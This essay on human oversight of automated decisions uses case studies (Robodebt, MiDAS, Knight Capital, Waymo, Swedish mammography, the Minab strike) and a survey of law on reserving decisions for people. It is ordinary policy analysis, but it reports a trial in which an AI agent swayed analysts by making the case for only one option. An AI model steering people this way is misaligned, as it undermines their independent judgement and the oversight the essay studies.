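*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with agents. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using an agent to take a data science test that a large American company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, but they finished less of the test. The study is small, and people who delegate more may differ in other ways.

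Expertise doesn't always protect people, though. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the software. The site also describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did students. The students mostly admitted this, while the agents attributed their valuations to the house, the neighbourhood and their own judgement, much as Anthropic's analysts did.

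These findings may be compatible. Expertise helps when the agent makes a plain mistake that an expert can recognise, such as an invalid calculation. It may help less when the agent's suggestion is reasonable, or when software draws attention to one part of an image and away from another. An experienced insurance employee might catch a summary that confuses two patients but not notice one that describes progress only in terms of pain.

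The most discussed evidence of lost skill is a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor looks for precancerous growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

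A drop of six points could mean missed cancers, but the study can't show that AI caused it, because other things changed between the two periods it compared. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed, and the patients may have differed too. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, which would be a problem of attention and should be easier to reverse.

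New staff could be affected more than experienced ones. The doctors in Poland learned to find growths before they had AI, and the insurer's current employees learned to judge a back problem partly by reading hundreds of untidy files. Someone who joins after the agent takes over preparing the files may never learn to recognize when something is missing from one.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

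The simplest remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. People accepted wrong answers less often when they had to think before getting the AI's answer than when they were given an explanation. But they disliked the designs that worked best, so people may try to bypass them at work.

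The Anthropic trial suggests that the benefit is limited. Analysts who had already taken a side kept it only 40% of the time when the agent disagreed. Analysts overall went against the agent just 14% of the time, so taking a side first may help, or those who did so may have been more certain to begin with. Recording the first answer would at least show how often the agent changes people's minds, which the analysts' own explanations did not show.

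The opposite order worked best in the diagnosis study that Kahn described, so an insurer should probably compare both orders on its own cases before requiring one. Writing down a decision first also doesn't protect against a slanted summary, because the employee reads the summary before deciding.

Showing the case for each option deals with that problem more directly. According to KIberblick, the Anthropic researchers traced the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's view first. Turner proposes standing instructions for the agent to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial did not test any of these ideas.

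Research on AI debate offers some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read while two AI models argued for opposing answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and did better than when a single model argued for one answer. Those questions had correct answers, and the models could quote the story as evidence. It is less clear that debate helps with a question like how much pain justifies an operation. A polished case for refusing a clearly valid request could also do harm.

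Planted test cases are files with a known error that a firm mixes in with real work. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process. Those who saw the automation fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This supports showing people realistic failures, but the experiment used a single training session, and the effect might fade over months of correct summaries.

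The insurer can also use planted cases to measure how many errors an employee catches. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of files. An employee who decides 48 requests a day will see about one such file a day, and nobody will know about the mistakes the employee misses. If the insurer plants one more flawed file each working day, it will have planted 100 after 20 weeks. An employee who catches 60 of them probably has a true catch rate between 50% and 70%. The insurer has to remove these files before they affect a patient, and the errors have to resemble the agent's real ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, the insurer will overestimate how well its employees check.

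The Polish study did not test whether regular practice without AI would keep people from losing skill. The closest evidence comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots rarely flew by hand, but their physical control of the aircraft was still mostly good. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the usual display or recognising that an instrument had failed. An insurance employee would therefore need to practise the whole job, from raw records to a decision. Approving a few summaries with the recommendation hidden would leave out interpreting the records, which is the part they are most likely to forget.

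That kind of practice takes a lot of time. If the employee handles 5 of every 100 requests entirely by hand, at 60 minutes each, the 100 requests take 1,250 minutes instead of 1,000. The insurer loses a fifth of its output to maintain a skill it may seldom need. However, the requests done by hand also show what employees would have decided without the agent. If the insurer picks those requests at random and approvals are much more common among them than among the rest, the summaries may be pushing people towards refusal.

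Caseload limits have the weakest evidence, even though every other remedy depends on people having enough time. The rise in colonoscopies is consistent with busier doctors missing more, but also with other explanations. In the hiring experiment, recruiters who reviewed more interviews made slightly fewer offers, but Jabarian and Henkel warn that these recruiters may have differed in other ways, such as efficiency. Neither study deliberately varied the workload. An insurer could do so by randomly assigning employees either 48 or 30 requests a day and comparing how many planted errors each group catches.

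## Operations that removed the person, and what followed

Some organisations have taken the person out of a step instead of trying to keep reviewers attentive. Two governments that did this wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and a trading firm nearly went bankrupt in under an hour. But driverless cars now injure far fewer people than human drivers do, and Swedish hospitals found more breast cancers with much less work.

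### False debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the employee who checked whether a welfare recipient owed money. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because each fortnight's payment depended on it. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records. According to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, the software divided a person's annual income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what the person had reported.

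Suppose, with simplified figures, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13, the worker earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full benefit. The worker's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

| For the 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What averaging implies |
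|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit received | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

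Before Robodebt, the department used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the Law Society Journal. In those cases, staff also had other information suggesting that the average was reliable. Under Robodebt, the department planned to apply averaging to more than 850,000 possible overpayments. Spending an hour on each would have occupied about 530 employees for a year.

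The earlier checks worked because staff had evidence about the particular person, such as when they had been paid. An employee instructed to divide by 26 and sign the letter would have produced the same false debts.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people, while Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. Some borrowed money or used up their retirement savings to pay. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving notices.

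Recipients noticed the mistakes long before the government stopped making them. APRA, Australia's financial regulator, summarises the inquiry in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) and records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. An appeals tribunal also rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department kept using averaging on everyone else for almost three more years.

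In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The next year it settled a class action and reduced to zero the debts that relied on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry the government set up in 2022. The settlement covered about 430,000 debts and repayments of more than A$720 million. The Commission found that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal" and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government.

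### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether someone had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan, a local news site, reports that the system was "designed to operate without human oversight". It flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and many people had to pay back money they had been entitled to.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. That figure covers only the cases in that review. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a further review of about 28,000 cases. By May 2017, officials had reversed 47.5% of the cases they had looked at that year and confirmed the rest.

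If the first review covered the other 25,600 or so cases, and the 47.5% held for all 28,000, the findings were wrong in about 37,000 cases, or 69%. This rough estimate is close to Bridge Michigan's figure of 40,000 people with valid claims whom the system flagged. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, so it may have been reluctant to call them mistakes.

People can be overpaid unemployment benefits because they misread a form or an employer reported the wrong dates. A mismatch between two records can't show fraud by itself, since fraud depends on what the person knew and intended. An employee could have phoned the claimant to ask. A call would have taken far less time than Michigan's reviews, which did not end until August 2017, more than three years after the first findings. By then the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance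 Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Many of the findings were nevertheless correct, if the agency's later review is reliable. Some people had committed fraud, and a system that helps find them is useful. The agency could have used MiDAS to choose which claims its staff investigated, and let the staff decide which were fraudulent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

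At Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, a program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market without a person approving each one. On 1 August 2012, it was supposed to handle 212 small orders. Instead, it sent millions of orders over 45 minutes, which led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*.

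Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that a technician installed new code but missed one of the program's servers, and no second technician checked the installation. The old code on that server originally had a counter that stopped it from sending more small orders after it had filled the customer's order. Knight had since moved the counter and never retested the old code, which no longer stopped when the customer's order was filled.

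Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy (*Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, if an employee had needed ten minutes to notice the problem, find its cause and shut the program down, the firm would still have lost about $100 million.

A trading firm can see its trades immediately, so a lack of feedback did not cause Knight's loss. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent emails that identified an error in the program, but they were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them, according to the SEC. A person could have prevented the loss by acting on those emails, or earlier by checking the servers. Once trading began, only another program could have reacted quickly enough. The SEC faulted Knight for not having a program that compared outgoing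 orders with incoming ones.

The insurer works more slowly, but it could face the same problem if its agent sent a week's refusals overnight, because an employee arriving in the morning would be too late to stop the letters. The insurer could have the agent stop at a set limit, such as twice the usual number of refusals in a day, until someone has reviewed them.

### Cars without drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has removed the driver from its taxis. Its safety figures as of November 2026 cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo produced the figures itself by comparing its crashes, regardless of fault, with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

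| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the first two by division. There were so few serious crashes that chance could have affected the result, but even if Waymo had had six instead of three, the reduction would have been about 90%.

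Waymo has an interest in its own safety record, so independent evidence is important. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, analysed about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. The two studies count different kinds of crash in different periods, but both found that Waymo's cars crash much less overall. Waymo's research has undergone peer review, and the company reports its crashes to federal authorities (Quartz, 2026).

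The comparison is with an average across all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. A careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The average is still a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because the taxis replace average drivers.

According to an earlier version of Waymo's safety page, the company's human benchmarks are for surface streets and exclude freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. A car with an excellent record in cities can still handle a freeway closure badly.

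On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On another freeway, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt.

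Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety". Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to changes by Waymo, but they had not fixed the problem. After the November order, Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states but kept its cars running on city streets.

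One fault can repeat across a whole fleet, just as a misread rule can repeat across an insurer's requests, but Waymo could also take every car off the freeways at once. People at the company and the department still decided where the driverless cars could go. Waymo's cars cannot return to California's freeways until the company shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

### One radiologist instead of two

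In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Software scored each one from 1 to 10 for breast cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

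*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this arrangement or to the usual two readers without AI. The researchers then counted the cancers that screening had missed, called interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

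| | Two readers without AI | AI chooses one reader or two |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | baseline | 29% more |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading work | baseline | 44% less |

The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, reports the researchers' previously published figures for cancers found and workload. The reduction in workload implies about 1.12 readings per woman instead of two, so a second reader saw roughly one mammogram in eight.

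The researchers designed the trial to test whether the new arrangement was no worse than the old one, and HealthDay (2026) reports that it passed. For a programme short of radiologists, missing no more cancers with 44% less work is already a good result. AusDoc's headline credits AI with a 12% fall in interval cancers, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates come to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a gap of 11 could easily be chance.

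Some of the extra cancers that radiologists found at screening may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. If the AI arrangement had found only those, women would have had more treatment for no benefit. The cancer news site ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer in the following two years, so at least some of the extra cancers were probably worth finding.

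The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing. Choosing which mammograms got a second reader reduced the workload, but the highlighting may have helped radiologists find the additional cancers. An older program that marked suspicious areas made some skilled readers worse at finding difficult cancers, so the effect of such marks probably depends on the software.

A radiologist also still read every mammogram, including those the AI rated safest. The Swedish researchers removed a second opinion, which is a smaller step than removing the decision maker. An insurer that copied the trial would keep an employee on every request and drop the second reviewer for those its AI rated as clear.

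### The strike on a school in Minab

In military targeting, people may be present at the final decision but have little influence over it. Whether this happened is one of the questions about the strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran.

The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but there is no agreed final count. O'Connor (2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

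The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one American missile hit the school, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said in March that the military's preliminary findings matched that conclusion. President Trump had claimed otherwise. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility, and by late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

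Accounts of the cause come mostly from officials who have spoken to reporters about an unpublished inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises these accounts, drawing mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier, and some intelligence analysts had noticed them. But nobody had updated the main military targeting database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

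The most disputed part of the Minab strike is the role of AI. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other data and can suggest targets. Maven also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and officials familiar with the inquiry listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

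In March, sources gave a different account in Albergotti's (2026) *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They said the compound would have been on a list of targets that people had built over decades, and that AI at the time mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would normally have looked at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. These sources were describing usual practice, and some had left the military, so they may not have known what happened to this target.

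The two accounts agree that the record was outdated. They could also both be right about the rest, because people could have left the record uncorrected and the software could then have passed it on faster and with more apparent authority. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If so, that person would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones or looked up the school, which appeared in ordinary Iranian business listings.

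Reviewers may also have had little time. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many reviewers could work at once and had chosen some targets long before. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and that with so much automated preparation, a design flaw can cause "outsized problems".

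More automation could also have helped by giving the reviewer new evidence, which a second approval of the same file would not have provided. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

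The legal question is also disputed. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Their report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

### Who had to show that the decision was wrong

The harmful cases differ from the successful ones most clearly in who had to prove something.

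| Case | How someone could find an error | Could anyone undo the harm? | Who had to make the case | How long the problem lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Payslips | The debts, but not the distress | The recipient | More than four years |
| MiDAS | Asking the claimant | Partly, by refunds | The claimant | About a year and a half |
| Knight Capital | Live trading records | No | Nobody | 45 minutes |
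| Waymo on freeways | Police and public reports | No injuries reported | The company | At least May to November |
| MASAI | Cancers that appeared later | Not always | The researchers | No rise in missed cancers |
| Minab | New images or public listings | No | Anyone who doubted the target | Years, in the database |

The Swedish researchers had to show that having fewer mammograms read twice did not lead to more missed cancers. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction closures before they return to California's freeways. In Australia and Michigan, the government accused people first, and they had to find old payslips or explain themselves. Many could not, or paid because they assumed the government was right. At Minab, the site apparently stayed on the list because nobody had shown that it no longer belonged there.

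Good feedback was available in most of the harmful cases, but organisations did not look for it or did not act on it. The Australian department could have checked 200 of its calculated debts against payslips before sending any letters. If 20% of all the calculated debts were false, the sample would have contained about 40 false ones, enough to put the true rate roughly between 14% and 26%. At an hour per debt, the work would have taken one employee five weeks. The department could have measured its error rate far more easily than an insurer can find out whether a refused operation would have helped, because a person either earned the money in a given fortnight or did not.

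Appeals helped individuals but did not reliably correct the system. When Australia's tribunal rejected averaging in one person's case, everyone else's debts remained. To appeal, a person must also realise that the decision may be wrong and have the time and confidence to challenge it. The insurer could make each successful appeal more useful by searching for other patients it had refused for the same reason.

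A woman in the Swedish trial whose mammogram seemed clear could still see a doctor if she found a lump, although a later diagnosis can mean worse treatment. The children at Minab had no protection after the decision, so any effective check had to come before it.

At Knight, the harm happened faster than anyone could react, so the useful work for people was to test the program and set its limits beforehand. People had weeks or months to question Robodebt's letters, but it sent so many that correction came too late for hundreds of thousands of them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. His view fits Robodebt and MiDAS well but Minab less well, because a later check there could help only the next target.

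### Famous cases are a biased sample

Counting cases like these can't show how often removing a person causes harm. Suppose 1,000 agencies each automate a decision, and 20 of them cause serious harm by doing so. If inquiries expose ten of those 20, and only five of the other 980 agencies publish a careful evaluation, a reader will find serious harm in ten of the 15 documented cases, even though the true rate is 2%.

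The successes are a biased sample too. Waymo and the Swedish researchers measured injuries and missed cancers in ways outsiders could check. Most organisations do not do this, and a company with poor results has less reason to publish them. Both also worked on problems where the outcome eventually becomes clear, so their results are weak evidence about decisions such as hiring or insurance refusals, where no one learns what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

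Some of the best-known failures did not involve AI in the modern sense. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". Its central calculation divided yearly income by 26, which would have been just as wrong if done by hand. Knight's program followed old instructions on a server that someone had forgotten to update. A current AI agent might have requested payslips because a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money. It could also have applied the rule as given and written a more persuasive debt letter.

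These cases are therefore better evidence about removing checks than about the accuracy of today's AI. People also make terrible mistakes that automation didn't cause. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A fair comparison needs the error rate of the people who did the work before, which is available for Waymo and the Swedish trial but not for Robodebt or Minab.

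Undiscovered failures may be the most important gap in the record. Robodebt became a scandal partly because each victim received a letter stating a sum, and many knew the sum was wrong. But a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation may believe the operation was unnecessary.

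## Decisions that laws and company rules reserve for people

Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions before they are issued, and many companies have similar rules. The rules differ in which decisions they cover and how much the person must do.

### Credit scores and Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may automate these decisions only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

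The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having software recommend a refusal and a person sign it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

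The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the refusal, and the bank could not explain it properly because it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

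A prediction can therefore count legally as a decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding about the banks. A score that lenders often set aside might not count. The case also involved two separate companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when an insurer's own AI agent recommends a refusal and an employee signs it. The Court's concern that companies could evade the law by calling a decision preparation seems to apply there too.

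The Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The article is stricter for health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It also makes no exception for favourable decisions, so a European insurer cannot assume it may automate its approvals.

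### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from 5 February 2026, changing a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive rule with safeguards. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls the new rule "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

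A British lender can now refuse many loan applications automatically without first showing that an exception applies, but the customer can challenge the result. This shifts some of the work of finding mistakes to the customer, as Robodebt did to welfare recipients on a much larger scale. A health insurer gains less from the change because strict limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, according to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*.

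The British rules apply only when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO published draft guidance on this in March 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. The European Commission's current text requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Suppliers must also help users stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

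Article 14 gives people the ability to intervene but mostly doesn't require them to decide anything. The main exception is for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

*EU AI Act human oversight* explains that the organisation using the system also has duties. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This matters because a supplier cannot control how many files an insurer gives its staff each day. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on suppliers when design and working conditions also make people rely too much on AI.

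None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses such as hiring and lending, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, because the AI Act leaves data protection law in place.

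### Who may refuse treatment in California

California reserves a much narrower decision but requires more of the person who makes it. Under *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

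Software can still prepare the file, and it can probably approve requests, because the ban on software does not mention approvals and the law lets a health plan's ordinary staff make them. However, the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, so under a strict reading, approvals could require a clinician too.

The law limits how long an insurer can leave difficult requests in a queue. Once it has the information it needs, the insurer must normally decide within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and immediate danger. If it refuses, it must explain the clinical reasons and give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the refusal.

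California's regulators can inspect the software. The health plan regulator must check compliance in its regular surveys of each plan, and it can fine a plan for each failure. A wilful violation by a plan is a crime. But the law sets no minimum time for a clinician to spend on a file.

### What the California rule costs and protects

The law would stop the fictional insurer from automatically refusing requests with a 2% chance of being valid, even though its cost calculation slightly favoured doing so. It would also stop a less careful insurer that counted a wrong refusal as no worse than a wrong approval from automatically refusing requests with a 20% chance of being valid. The table uses the same invented error rates for the reviewer as before, 10% for valid requests and 20% for invalid ones, and allows ten minutes for each review.

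| For 1,000 requests | 2% are valid | 20% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests refused if software decides | 20 | 200 |
| Valid requests refused if a clinician decides | 2 | 20 |
| Invalid requests the clinician approves | 196 | 160 |
| Clinicians' time | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Clinicians' time per wrong refusal prevented | 9.3 hours | 56 minutes |

In the first group, the law helps 18 patients. For each wrong refusal it avoids, the insurer loses about 16 units in staff time and wrong approvals, more than the 10 units of harm that the calculation assigned to a wrong refusal. The true loss would be higher still, because a licensed clinician costs more than the employee in the original example.

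In the second group, the same hours of work help 180 patients. The law therefore takes more work per patient helped when an insurer already gives proper weight to patients' losses than when it does not. A regulator can't easily tell which insurers give proper weight to these losses, because that depends on how each one set up its software. This is a good argument for applying the law to all of them.

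These benefits depend on the clinicians reading the files. If they spent one minute on each request and signed every refusal, the insurer would still pay for 17 hours of their time, and no patient would be better off.

### Similar laws in other states

In its *Briefing Book 2026*, the Kansas Legislative Research Department describes laws that Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed in 2025. Seven more states followed in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws on refusing treatment vary in how much they require of the person:

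| State | Rule on refusals | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | AI may not refuse care as medically unnecessary | Passed 2025 |
| Arizona | A clinician must independently review the request first | Passed 2025 |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the only basis | Passed 2025 |
| Washington | Only a licensed professional may refuse | June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may do the first review but not be the only basis | July 2026 |
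| Alabama | AI may not decide alone, and insurers must disclose its use | October 2026 |
| Colorado | A qualified professional must review the refusal | January 2027 |
| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve the refusal | January 2027 |
| Utah | The reviewer must use independent medical judgement | January 2027 |

A rule that AI may not be the "only basis" for a refusal is the easiest to satisfy without changing much. An insurer could argue that it complies whenever an employee reads the AI's recommendation and agrees. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) reports that reviewers in Utah may not rely solely on any other source. That wording is harder to get around because an insurer would have to show that the reviewer formed their own opinion.

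Some states also collect figures that could reveal careless review. RISE reports that Washington requires annual reports on refusals that involved AI, and Utah requires insurers to publish how often they approve and refuse requests. Maryland requires quarterly reports and lets its insurance commissioner investigate large increases in refusals. If an insurer's refusals doubled after it installed new software, a regulator could ask why, even if a clinician had signed each refusal.

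Patients can also sue. The Kansas researchers describe a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare over Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare. The plaintiffs allege that the company used an AI model to override doctors, knowing that the model was wrong 90% of the time. In February 2025 a federal court let part of the case proceed because the company may have broken its contract with patients. The court has not ruled on whether the plaintiffs' allegation is true. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required a doctor or another suitable health professional to review Medicare Advantage plans' refusals on medical grounds.

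In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump sought to override most state regulation of AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. All seven of the 2026 state laws passed after that order.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). American officials told reporters that the United States and China had never said this together before (transcript, American Presidency Project).

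The reasons for reserving this decision for people are unusually strong, since nobody can undo a nuclear strike or measure beforehand how often a machine would be right. But the commitment is a single sentence in a meeting summary. It does not define human control or give either country a way to check on the other.

It also covers the decision but doesn't mention the preparation behind it. If an AI system warned of an incoming attack and a president had only minutes to respond, the president would formally decide but would have little information besides the warning. The people who approved the strike on the school in Minab may have similarly depended on an outdated database.

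### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

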